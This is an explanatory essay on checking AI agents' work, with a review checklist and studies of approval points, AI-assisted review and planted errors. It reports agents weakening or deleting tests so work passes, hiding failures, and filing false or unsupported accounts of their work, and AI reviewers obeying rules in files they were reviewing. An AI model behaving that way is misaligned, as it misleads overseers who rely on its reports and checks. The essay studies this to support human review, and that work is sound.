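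Each group wrote out its research question without hinting at promising approaches. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper on each question. They couldn't look up the answers, because nobody had published them. An author from each original team graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The agents searched the literature, repaired their computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable version. But both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

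David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, called its experiments and choices of method "bizarre". The personality traits it studied looked hand-picked, one of its measures may have been circular, and the prose often made it unclear what the agent had done. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, objected to its central inference. The agent had concluded that there was no useful signal inside the model, but it had tested only a few signals, and six failed attempts can't support that conclusion.

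A reviewer who checked only whether the work was honest and reproducible would have found little wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the agents' records that they had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and supplied a script that reproduced every result. But the agents did poorly at deciding what to test and when to stop. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

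AI reviewers had noticed many of the same faults. The agents sent their drafts to other AI systems and revised them repeatedly, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But it listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Africa and Nguyen added a judgement about which faults mattered. It isn't clear that the AI reviewer could tell good papers from bad, since it might have rejected everything. The experiment can't fully rule that out for the human reviewers either, because neither paper was good, but they didn't dismiss all of the agents' work. Both were impressed by the literature searches and said that the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

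### Why these reviewers were unusually well placed

Africa and Nguyen had spent months on the questions they were grading. They knew which approaches were promising and had their own results to compare with the agent's. Rudge similarly knew the field of Deloitte's report well enough to notice a book that didn't belong in it. The two graders also had only one paper each to review and nothing to lose by rejecting it, while a manager who has promised a client a report by Friday has more to lose.

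Kirgis and colleagues argue that their design resembles how researchers might delegate whole projects to agents and judge the results. It does in one respect, since the person who set the question also reviews the answer. But a manager usually gives an agent a question because nobody has answered it yet. If she had already spent months on it and had her own results, she would hardly need the agent's. The questions she gives a junior colleague are usually unanswered too, but she can ask him every few days what he has tried, and tell him to keep looking before he builds a paper on six failures.

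Knowing the answer could also have made the graders unfair. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they may have preferred their own approach, and both are co-authors of the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The same weaknesses appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The result is therefore less likely to be specific to one model, but the graders may still have been biased.

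The case also doesn't show that rejecting such papers takes this much expertise, since a less expert reviewer might well have rejected them too. Both papers were hard to follow, and both exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread. Expertise would matter more with a clear, well-presented paper that drew the same unjustified conclusion, but neither agent produced one.

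## Checking finished work for an agent's typical errors

In the cases above, people found mistakes by comparing the work with something outside it: a library catalogue, a calculator, or their own unpublished results. A reviewer can make such comparisons on purpose. The eight steps below cover the failure modes researchers have documented in agents' work. Nobody has tested them together, and the support for individual steps ranges from a controlled experiment to one engineer's advice.

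| Step | Can expose | Cannot expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the requirement before reading the agent's summary | A sound solution to the wrong problem | A rule that the reviewer doesn't know either |
| 2. Look first at changes to tests and build settings | Deleted, skipped or weakened tests, and expected results that contradict the requirement | Faults in behaviour that no test covers |
| 3. Compare the summary with the change | Claimed work that isn't there, and changes nobody asked for | Anything missing from both |
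| 4. Search for duplicated functions | A second version of something the project already has | A fault in the older version |
| 5. Trace one critical path, including its failure case | Wrong logic and hidden failures on that path | Errors on other paths |
| 6. Break the code on purpose | Tests that pass whatever the code does | Tests that expect the wrong result |
| 7. Ask what is missing | Silent omissions | Needs that nobody in the review knows about |
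| 8. Name the person who will maintain it | Code that nobody on the team can explain | Any particular error in the code |

### The steps on the checkout change

Before looking at the pull request, the reviewer reads the shop's one-line request and writes down what a few baskets should cost. Later he runs the same baskets through the agent's code.

| Basket | Correct price | Agent's price |
|---|---|---|
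| Goods for €99.99 | €99.99 | €99.99 |
| Goods for €100 | €90 | €90 |
| A €60 coat and a €50 gift card | €110 | €99 |
| A €120 coat and a €50 gift card | €158 | €153 |

In the last basket, the coat alone reaches €100, but the request doesn't specify whether the discount should also apply to the gift card. The reviewer asks the manager who sets prices, and she says no, because the shop would again be selling store credit at a discount. A reviewer who never thought of gift cards would have written only the first two rows, both of which the agent's code gets right.

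The order matters because the agent's summary could shape what the reviewer expects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an experiment in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's answer, such as having them commit to their own answer first. Among the 199 participants, these measures reduced overreliance but explanations did not. Some overreliance remained, and participants most disliked the measures that worked best. This is the best experimental support for any of the eight steps, though the participants weren't reviewing code.

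**2. Tests and build settings.** Build settings control which tests run and what counts as a pass. An agent can turn a failing test run into a pass by deleting a test or changing a setting. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* advises reviewers to stop at any change that weakens these checks until someone justifies it. Warning signs include removed, renamed or skipped tests, and a lower minimum for the share of code that tests must run.

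The agent at the shop has not changed the settings. The reviewer then reads only the expected prices in the eleven tests and compares them with his list. One test expects €99 where he wrote €110, so he finds the mistake before reading any of the pricing code.

He also looks for mocks, which are stand-ins for real parts of a program. A stand-in for the bank's payment service is sensible, but a test of the price calculation that replaces the calculation itself checks nothing. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Hora and Robbes that agents added mocks in 36 percent of their commits that changed tests, compared with 26 percent for other authors.

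**3. Comparing the summary with the change.** An agent's description might say that the discount works "on the website and in the app" when the list of changed files, which comes from GitHub and not from the agent, contains nothing from the app. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can spot misleading descriptions, includes questions that human reviewers can use too. They ask whether the description matches the changes, whether the author modified the parts it mentions, whether the scope is right, and whether anything important is missing or anything is false. Gong and colleagues found both invented and omitted changes in agents' descriptions, so reviewers can find real errors this way, but nobody has measured how many more they catch by making the comparison.

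**4. Searching for duplicated functions.** The agent has written a new function to round prices, but the shop already has one. The existing function rounds half a cent up, while the agent's rounds it to the nearest even cent. On an order of €100.05, the discounted price is €90.045. The checkout charges €90.04, but the invoice, which uses the old function, shows €90.05. The two functions have different names, so the reviewer has to search for what the code does, for example by looking at how the invoice gets its prices.

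GitHub says the most worthwhile thing a reviewer can do is search the project for existing code that a new function duplicates. It cites *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026), which compared the new functions in each pull request with those already in the project and recorded how similar the closest match was. On a scale where 1 means practically the same, agents' requests averaged 0.29 and people's 0.15. This is some support for searching, but all 617 requests came from one project, and a function that resembles another isn't necessarily a needless copy.

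**5. Tracing one critical path.** The reviewer follows the price from the basket to the payment and checks what happens if any step fails. The agent's code reads the €100 threshold from a settings file. If it can't read the file, it uses zero instead, so every order gets 10 percent off and no error message appears. According to a tutorial on Real Python, a site that teaches programming, agents often hide failures this way.

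The evidence for tracing comes from what agents get wrong. According to *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), 13.5 percent of agents' claims about how existing code works were wrong, as were 14.7 percent of claims about how a fix works. Most of the wrong claims named real parts of the program, so they looked plausible until someone followed the code. Only 5.5 percent of claims about the task's requirements were wrong, and two thirds of those errors applied a requirement to too many or too few cases, as happened with the gift cards.

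**6. Breaking the code on purpose.** The reviewer changes "€100 or more" to "more than €100" in a private copy of the code and runs the tests. One test fails, as it should. He then makes the code ignore the discount in the final payment, and all eleven tests pass, so no test checks what the customer is charged. Programmers call this mutation testing, and tools can make many such changes automatically.

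GitHub recommends a simpler check: requiring a new test that fails on the old code. This would have exposed many of the useless tests in *Merged, Not Measured*, but it would give false reassurance at the shop. The old code had no discount and correctly charged €110 for the coat and the gift card. The test wrongly expects €99, so it fails on the old code and passes on the new.

**7. The reviewer asks what is missing.** They put the description aside and list what else a price rule affects, such as refunds, invoices and a way to switch the discount off. A customer who buys two €55 shirts pays €99. If she returns one, should she get back €49.50, or less because the remaining shirt wouldn't have earned a discount? The agent's change doesn't deal with refunds. This step requires knowledge of the business and its past accidents, which GitHub's guide also says agents lack. The advice is based on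 practitioners' judgement.

**8. Naming the maintainer.** Someone has to repair the rule if it fails on a Saturday, so the work needs a named maintainer. Jarmak warns that naming a person who can't reject or change the work gives that person responsibility without control. She also suggests testing the person's understanding by having them predict what an action will affect and how to undo it before they see the answers. At the shop, the maintainer might have to say which pages use the new rule. Jarmak says she has no strong evidence for her advice on assigning responsibility.

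### When the reviewer needs more than the finished work

The reviewer can check a price from the code alone but needs other records to answer some questions. The prompt shows who made a decision. If the manager told the agent to count everything in the basket, she made the gift-card mistake and the agent followed her instructions. If the agent writes in its summary that the tests passed, the reviewer needs the raw test results, because the agent may have run the tests before its last edit. The reviewer needs the action log, a record of the agent's commands and edits, when the agent could have done something that left no trace in the finished work, such as changing the live database or trying twelve analyses and reporting only the best one.

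In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 agents' reports with the records of what the agents had done. In 37 percent of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. This is higher than the share of replies in which Leith found an inaccuracy, perhaps partly because Yang and colleagues also counted claims that might be true but lacked support.

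In one example, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the program and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. Running the program exposed the false claim, but comparing the summary with the changed files wouldn't have, because the agent had made the edit it described.

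The agent's explanation of its work is another claim to check. Jarmak distinguishes an explanation of why something might be right from evidence that lets the reviewer discover it is wrong. "Gift cards count because they are part of the order total" is clear but wrong at this shop. A reviewer could discover the error from an example basket containing a gift card, shown with the price the code calculates. Jarmak cites a research review by Fok and Weld, which found that explanations rarely helped a person and an AI do better together than either did alone, unless the explanations helped the person verify the answer.

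Asking the agent whether it is sure doesn't settle much either. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), practitioners complained that agents sound certain and then reverse themselves when challenged. Yang and colleagues started another part of their study with 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. Even with the records, they couldn't determine exactly what was wrong with 56 of the claims. A reviewer learns more by asking the agent for the command it ran, the output and the version of the code on which the command ran.

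A full log can be far longer than the change, so the reviewer usually searches it for particular commands. Software can help. Yang and colleagues built a checker that uses GPT-6 Astra to look for a list of the kinds of misreporting they had found. It scored 93 percent on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, compared with about 80 percent when they just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims. A specific list seems to help a model check reports, though the same researchers wrote the list and labelled the reports, and people may not benefit in the same way.

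### Shorter checks for reports and analyses

To check a report, the reviewer opens every cited source, recomputes the key figures, and compares the report with its sources to find omissions. Opening the sources exposes invented references and real ones that don't support the claims they're cited for. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a guide for researchers, suggests a lighter check of verifying the 20 to 30 percent of citations that the main argument depends on and spot-checking the rest.

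Spot checks can miss a few invented sources. If 4 of a report's 40 references don't exist, a reviewer who opens 10 at random has a 30 percent chance of missing all four. Confirming that a source exists takes perhaps a minute, so it makes sense to check all 40 and save the careful reading for the sources that matter most.

Recomputing the figures would have caught the wrong totals in Deloitte's report for Western Australia, but it can't show that the right numbers were used. Suppose an agent reports that a shop's discount raised sales by 12 percent, from €50,000 to €56,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the shop's order records also show that returns rose by €5,000. The reviewer finds this only by checking the records for what the report omitted. MIDAS warns that AI summaries often make evidence look more consistent or conclusive than it is. It suggests asking a model in a fresh session what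 the work leaves out, but that model may miss the same things as the first.

To check an analysis, the reviewer reruns it from the raw data in an empty folder. This exposes missing files, steps run in the wrong order, and results that the code doesn't produce, but not bad reasoning. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied supplied a script that reproduced every result, and the experts still rejected both papers.

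If the analysis trains a model to make predictions, the reviewer also checks that no test data leaked into the training data. Test data should show how well the model handles cases it hasn't seen. Suppose the shop wants to predict which customers will buy again, and 40 percent of the customers in the test data also appear in the training data. If the model has memorised those customers and is right about 60 percent of new ones, its measured accuracy is

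0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 60% = 76%.

Rerunning the analysis would give 76 percent again, so to find the leak, the reviewer has to look for customers who appear in both sets, and for information the shop wouldn't have had when it made the prediction, such as the date of the second purchase. He should also ask where the outcomes came from. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the agent could invent the labels showing who had left the company, and keeping the two sets apart wouldn't have fixed that.

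### What to do after finding an error

When a junior colleague miscounts gift cards, the reviewer explains the reason for the rule and may ask her to find other places where it applies. An agent starts its next task without that lesson, so the reviewer has to check the agent's other work for the same error himself and make it less likely to recur.

He starts with changes that the same version of the agent made to anything involving prices. If the agent counted gift cards towards this threshold, it may have counted them towards free delivery too. He can find those changes only if the project recorded which version of the agent made them. Jarmak notes that such records can disappear when programmers combine or copy commits, so a company should test whether they survive its usual way of merging. He should also search code written by people, since anyone who copied the agent's function copied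 the mistake.

To stop the fault from returning, he can add a line to the instruction file or write an automatic test. Voria and colleagues studied 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits that agents made under them. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others essentially never. The study covers only instructions that a script can check in the finished code, so it doesn't show how well agents follow a business rule about gift cards.

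Jarmak cites an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which long instruction files didn't improve agents' success and raised costs by about 20 percent. Voria and colleagues summarise the same experiment a little differently, reporting slightly better results with files written by developers and slightly worse results with files written by a model. The experiment tested the effect of whole files on overall success, so adding one line could still prevent a particular mistake.

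The reviewer can test whether the new line helps prevent the mistake by giving the agent the original request ten times with the line and ten times without it. If the mistake appears in six runs without the line and in none with it, the line almost certainly helps. If the mistake appears in only one run without the line, ten clean runs with the line are weak evidence that it helps, because a mistake with a 10 percent chance of occurring in each run will be absent from all ten runs about 35 percent of the time.

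The automatic test charges for a basket containing a €60 coat and a €50 gift card, and fails unless the price is €110. It works even if the agent doesn't read its instructions, and it also checks changes made by people. But it protects only the cases it contains, and only as long as nobody weakens it, which is another reason to look at changes to tests first.

If the person who wrote the request is a junior who didn't know about gift cards, the reviewer should also teach her about them, just as he would have if she had written the code herself.

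### How the published guides differ

The guides recommend largely the same checks, but in different orders. GitHub's documentation starts with automated tests and security scanners, followed by whether the code solves the right problem. GitHub's blog post starts with the size of the change and the build settings, and allots ten minutes to the whole review, including three for tracing the most important path. Real Python starts with the intent of the change. Real Python's order is better for the discount rule, because a reviewer who first sees eleven passing tests may relax before considering gift cards.

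GitHub sells a coding agent and an automated reviewer, and in its post it recommends running that reviewer first. The rest of its advice may still be right, and much of it would slow customers down. But GitHub also overstates its evidence when it cites *More Code, Less Reuse* as showing that reviewers feel better about approving agents' code. The study used emotion-detection software to classify review comments and found more neutral, joyful and sad ones on agents' pull requests, but it didn't ask reviewers how they felt about approving the code.

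Real Python says most of its review steps also apply to a teammate's code, and that agents' mistakes are easier to predict than people's. But Glyph finds a model's mistakes hard to predict. Both can be right if reviewers can predict the kinds of mistake but not where they occur. For example, a reviewer may know that agents often hide failures without knowing which of 140 lines hides one.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, some of whom work for the toolmaker JetBrains, developed a layered workflow with practitioners. At the overview level, diagrams and a guided explanation show what the change does. At the file level, a tool estimates the risk of each file and line, an AI "judge" marks possible problems with traffic lights, and a "security cage" limits what the agent can do. At the last level, the tool divides the change into chunks, the smallest groups of edits that work on their own. The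 workflow is meant to direct attention to risky parts, since an agent presents all its code with the same confidence.

Risk is hard to measure. The researchers suggest rating files and lines that programmers rarely change as riskier than those they change often. But a shop may change its checkout pricing code every week, so a discount rule in that code could get a low risk rating even though it handles money. The judge's marks also come from a language model, and the researchers warn that these marks can only guide attention.

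The evidence for the workflow is a survey of practitioners' opinions. The researchers discarded 54 of the 97 responses because a language model seemed to have written them. The remaining 43 respondents, about a third of whom had taken part in the earlier workshops, watched an animated demonstration. On average, they rated the three levels between 3.5 and 3.9 out of 5, and 63% expected the workflow to take less effort than their current tools. Nobody reviewed code with the prototype, so the study doesn't show that the workflow catches more errors.

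*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and Tuna, 2026) proposes that specialised agents do much of the checking while people control the decisions at set points. The paper presents a vision and a research agenda but does not test the proposal.

### Cost and depth

The full procedure might take an hour for the discount rule. If the shop's agents submit 30 changes a week, spending an hour on each would take 30 hours. Suppose that 5 affect prices or payments, 15 affect other parts of the program, and 10 only correct text. Spending an hour on each price or payment change, ten minutes on each change to other parts of the program, and two minutes on each text correction would take just under eight hours.

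The saving depends on sorting the changes correctly. The reviewer should sort them by what they touch and how much harm a mistake there could do. Size is a poor guide because a one-character edit can change "€100 or more" to "more than €100", and the agent's description may be wrong. Each month, the reviewer should also fully check a few changes sorted as harmless to see whether the sorting works.

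Large companies already sort changes this way. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that approves and merges some simpler changes automatically and sends riskier ones to people. The paper reports a 35 percent cut in review time, but that figure doesn't measure missed errors.

A reviewer can also send a change back before reviewing it. Salesforce reports that large AI-assisted changes overloaded its senior reviewers and weakened the protection that a second reviewer should give. In its post, GitHub suggests asking for a smaller change if the pull request touches more than five unrelated files or if the reviewer can't state its purpose in one sentence. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, says that whoever submits a change should include evidence that it works. At the shop, that person could supply a table of baskets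 and prices, and the reviewer would add any missing cases.

Skipping the checks has drawbacks too. Yang and colleagues found that when users challenged an agent's false or unsupported claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's working time. Those figures don't include the time users spent reading and thinking, or the consequences of claims that nobody challenged.

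Having another agent do the checks saves the reviewer some time but adds computing costs. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) studied 465 pull requests by agents and found that agents reviewing badly structured code did more work without making more comments. The finding is exploratory, but it suggests that teams with badly structured code may pay more for automated review without getting more from it.

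### Keeping the checklist current

A checklist based on one model's mistakes may be out of date when the next model is released. Reviewers would then spend time on errors that have become rare and miss new ones. Real Python notes that the most advanced models invent far fewer software packages than smaller ones, so looking up each package by hand may already catch few errors. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues expect parts of their workflow to matter less as agents get better at explaining their work.

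The objection applies more to some steps than to others. Writing down the correct prices and following a payment through the code are useful whichever mistakes the agent tends to make, but searching for duplicated functions is worth the time only while agents keep duplicating things. A team can therefore keep the eight steps and attach a short, dated list of specific faults, with the agent version that produced each one. When the version changes, the team can give the new agent the old tasks that exposed those faults and drop the manual checks for faults that no longer appear. An automatic test takes almost no effort to keep, so the gift-card test should stay whichever agent the shop uses next.

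## Trials of approval points, planted errors and AI help for reviewers

Besides using a checklist to change how reviewers examine finished work, an organisation can change the review process. It can have people approve an agent's plan before the work continues, give reviewers an AI assistant, add an AI system as a second reviewer, or put known mistakes in reviewers' queues to see whether they find them.

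### Approval points during the work

At an approval point, the work stops until a person decides whether it may continue. A senior colleague does this informally when he asks to see a junior's plan before she starts. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried approval points on AI agents that carried out 280 social science studies, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

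In half of the main experiment's 200 runs, a person had to approve the research question, then the method for telling cause from coincidence, and finally publication. The person made the first two decisions before seeing the final estimates, so attractive results couldn't influence them. In the other half, the agents worked without approval. Three experts then judged each run without knowing whether it had included approval points. Zhu and colleagues counted 72 percent of the runs without approval points as failures, compared with 16 percent of those with them. Invented references or facts were the main fault in 21 of the runs without approval points and in three of the others.

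Approval points can't take all the credit, because the two halves also differed in another way. In the runs with approval points, fixed code prepared the data and calculated the estimates, while in the other runs the agents wrote that code themselves. A further 80 runs separated the two changes, with 20 runs for each combination:

| Failure rate | With approval points | Without approval points |
|---|---|---|
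| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the agents | 45% | 70% |

Approval points therefore reduced failures by 15 or 25 percentage points, not 56. Across all 80 runs, 13 of the 40 with approval points failed, compared with 21 of the 40 without. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

Zhu and colleagues also count a stopped project as a success. They record a failure only when a flawed study goes forward, so a run in which the person finds a flaw and refuses to approve the study counts in favour of approval points. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid misleading readers. But it biases the comparison towards approval points, because nobody can stop a study in the runs without them.

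If 50 of 100 studies are flawed and a person rejects half of all the studies at random, claiming each time to have found a flaw, failures fall from 50 to 25. But the person also rejects 25 sound studies, which the failure rate doesn't count, and a published study is as likely to be flawed as before. Rejecting 43 percent of runs at random would be enough to reduce the 35 percent in the table to 20 percent.

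The people in the experiment don't seem to have decided at random. In one run, the agents studied whether rural health insurance in China had reduced inflammation by comparing rural with urban residents. That comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and a check in the fixed code showed that they had already diverged before the insurance began. The agents played this down in early drafts but acknowledged it in later ones, and the person refused to approve publication.

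Zhu and colleagues don't report how many runs ended in a refusal. The experts judged that 35 of the 100 runs with approval points lacked a credible method, but only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 runs with a weak method were therefore not counted, presumably because a person had stopped them. Judged on method alone, 35 percent of the runs with approval points fell short, against 69 percent of the comparison runs. That is still a large improvement, though the fixed code may have contributed to it. The experts also can't have been fully blind to which runs had approval points, since a record that ends in a refusal shows that a person was reviewing the run.

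A fuller comparison would also count the sound studies that people approved and the time they spent. Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long each decision took, so their experiment can't show whether approval points are a better use of reviewers' time than reading the finished paper. Stopping an agent wastes little, since each run took 20 to 25 minutes and cost about a dollar, whereas rejecting a junior's study at the end may waste months of the junior's work. A supervisor therefore has less reason to approve a weak study from an agent than from a junior.

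Early approval of the agent's plan helps most with errors that start with a decision, such as which items count towards the shop's €100, as long as the plan states that decision.

### AI help that spreads the AI's mistakes

An AI assistant can look at the work first and suggest an answer to the reviewer. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions. Many resembled parts of a reviewer's job, such as deciding whether a model was lying or whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Usually three people answered each question under each arrangement, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

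Under one arrangement, people worked without help. Under another, they saw up to three possible answers from a Claude Sonnet model, in random order and each with a short reason. Under the last, a Gemini model split the question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Shi and colleagues also had each model answer every question by itself, to establish where it was right and where it was wrong. Their percentages work out as follows:

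| Correct group answers per 1,000 questions | Without help | With that model's help |
|---|---|---|
| 653 questions that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
| 347 questions that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| **All questions, Sonnet** | **625** | **617** |
| 634 questions that Gemini got right | 493 | 565 |
| 366 questions that Gemini got wrong | 132 | 80 |
| **All questions, Gemini** | **625** | **645** |

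With Sonnet's help, overall accuracy fell slightly, and where Sonnet was wrong, the share of correct group answers fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. With Gemini's help, overall accuracy rose, but where Gemini was wrong, the share of correct group answers still fell, from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. Overall accuracy alone can therefore mislead a manager about whether AI help improved the review, because a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors, and people with help caught fewer of them.

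The suggestions people saw often included the right answer. In the questions about lying, when Sonnet preferred a wrong answer but also suggested the right one, people who chose one of its suggestions picked the right one only 11 percent of the time. The wrong answer may have come with a more convincing reason. People didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. Gemini was supposed to leave the difficult parts to people, but on questions about different cultures it filled in 96 percent of the parts itself.

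Shi and colleagues collected the three sets of answers in separate rounds and can't show that they assigned people at random, so the raters who had help may have differed from those who didn't. The fall occurred with both kinds of help, which makes a difference between the raters a less likely explanation, but both comparisons use the same unaided group.

### An assistant that improved legal review

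A trial of AI help with legal review had a better result. A court issues a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Court staff in Los Angeles check up to 30,000 requests for these judgments in debt cases each year, spending about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 granted requests and concluded that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to enforce.

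They then built an assistant that checks each case against seven legal requirements. A language model first extracts the relevant quotations and tables from the case files. Ordinary software looks for each one in the original documents and discards any it can't find. After this check, the model writes a recommendation with links to the highlighted passages.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, and a random half of them had the assistant. The assistant raised average accuracy on a requirement by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 to 94 percent, and reduced the time the students needed by 25.9 percent.

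Most of that gain came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that students with the assistant made about 76 fewer mistakes in 1,428 decisions. They caught 75 of the 89 defects in those decisions, while the unaided students caught 67, a difference that could be chance. The rest of the gain was almost 70 fewer objections to sound filings. Fewer false alarms are valuable in a busy court, but they don't show that the assistant helps reviewers catch more defects.

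### Why the two results differ

The simplest explanation is that the legal assistant was right more often. By itself, it gave the correct answer on about 93 percent of decisions, compared with 65 percent for Sonnet in the other study. Sonnet's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 7.3 points where it was right and lowered it by 16.1 points where it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to an assistant that was right 93 percent of the time, their accuracy would change by

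0.93 × 7.3 − 0.07 × 16.1 = 5.7 points,

which is close to the 5.3 points that Worledge and colleagues measured. The match is partly luck, since the people and tasks were so different. But it means that the law students need not have been any better at resisting wrong advice. They did accept some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, although they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On the same assumptions, help starts to pay once the assistant is right about 69 percent of the time.

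The citations probably helped too. A student can confirm the date of a last payment in seconds by reading a highlighted line, but has to search about 55 pages to find it unaided. The largest significant gains in accuracy were on three requirements that involve this kind of search. By contrast, Sonnet's short reasons gave people much less to check. Shi and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. But Worledge and colleagues didn't test a version of their assistant without citations, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from the citations.

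The tasks and people also differed. The law students had just practised the exact task, and most of the answers were in the files, whereas there may be no single line that shows whether a model is lying.

For the shop, this suggests using an assistant to find things, such as the clause about gift cards in the shop's terms or the test that covers them, and being warier of its opinion on whether the change is ready to merge. If the agent and the assistant run on the same model, the assistant is most likely to be wrong where the agent was, so its average accuracy would be a poor guide to how much it helps. The court didn't have this problem, because debt buyers had filed the cases and there was no particular reason for the assistant to go wrong where they had.

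The law students used the assistant for a single session. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, which could show whether people check the citations less as they get used to finding them correct.

### AI as a second reviewer

If the AI reviews the work separately, it can't sway the human reviewer before he forms his own view. Shi and colleagues' data suggest that pairing a person with an AI has potential, because people and models make different mistakes. If a judge always picked the right answer when either member of the pair had it, a person and a model would together score 78 to 79 percent on the questions set aside for testing. Sonnet and Gemini would score 74.9 percent, because the two models' errors overlap more.

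It is hard to know which of the two sources to believe. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and reviewer. Even with the best rule for choosing between the sources in each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better source.

A reviewer of code or a report doesn't have to choose in this way, because he can investigate every concern either side raises. The value of an AI reviewer then depends on which problems it finds and how many of its complaints are false.

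Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied reviews of instruction files, which are hard to check because no automated test can establish whether a rule in them is true or necessary. In 109 of the 139 pull requests where both people and AI systems had reviewed an AI-written file, people raised a substantive concern that the AI had missed. The paper doesn't report how often the AI caught problems that people missed, so the figure doesn't establish that people are the better reviewers.

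It does show that people added something, and the comments suggest that they caught different problems from the AI reviewers. AI reviewers commented most on formatting, inconsistencies and broken links. People more often noticed that something was missing or untrue, or asked whether a rule should exist. In one project, a person pointed out that the file described a directory the project didn't have.

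The researchers then tested three current agents on 1,912 concerns that people had raised. The best agent found 3.9 percent of them, and all three together found 6.9 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because a second person might also have raised few of the same concerns. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark of ordinary code review in which single tools found 20 to 32 percent of the problems, so the result doesn't carry over to all review. They also found that in several cases the AI reviewer treated the instruction file it was reviewing as instructions to itself and obeyed the rules it was supposed to question.

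AI reviewers did much better in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, for which Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. He inserted some and created others by deleting information a reader would need. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the one that looked best, but no system pointed out that it was missing. If the systems had missed errors independently of one another, the five best alone would together have missed fewer than one error in 100. So the systems tend to miss the same errors, and these resemble the omissions that agents make in their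 own work without reporting them. A second AI reviewer is therefore least likely to help when the shop's agent has forgotten the phone app.

Litvak didn't measure false positives, which are complaints about things that aren't wrong. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about seven for every planted error it found. Some of the other comments may be correct, because the papers had faults besides the planted ones, but a person would have to check them. At two minutes per comment, that would take an hour and 40 minutes per paper. Pooling the comments from all eleven versions in Litvak's main table would give 3,641 comments, which would take about 12 hours per paper to check if nobody removed the duplicates first.

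He also didn't test human reviewers on the same papers, so an expert might score higher or lower than 71. An AI judge decided which comments matched a planted error, and he checked only some of its decisions. The catch rates also depend on which errors he chose. The systems found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he replaced it with a harder one.

### Planted errors in ordinary review

Litvak's method can also measure human reviewers, who don't normally learn what they have missed. At the shop, a programmer outside the review team could copy a change that experienced staff have already checked thoroughly and put one mistake in the copy, such as a test that expects the wrong price. She submits it from the agent's usual account with a normal description. The reviewer knows that the company plants errors, but not when. She records a catch if he objects to the mistake and a miss if he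 approves the change. The system automatically blocks the merge either way, and she tells him the result the same day.

If reviewers catch 26 of 40 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 65 percent, and the true rate probably lies between 50 and 78 percent. This rate can be used to roughly estimate how many real errors they missed. Suppose the same reviewers found 13 real errors of that kind over the same months. If they caught 65 percent of those too, there were about 20, and they missed seven. If the catch rate was between 50 and 78 percent, they missed between about four and 13.

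Planted errors give a reliable estimate of how many real errors escaped only if the real ones are as easy to find. If reviewers catch 30 percent of the real errors and found 13, there were about 43 and 30 escaped. Whoever plants the errors should therefore copy mistakes that agents have made in the same project instead of inventing them.

A reviewer who objects to every change will catch every planted error, so the programme also has to count objections to sound changes. Gan and Gan combine the two rates in a standard measure of sensitivity,

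*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

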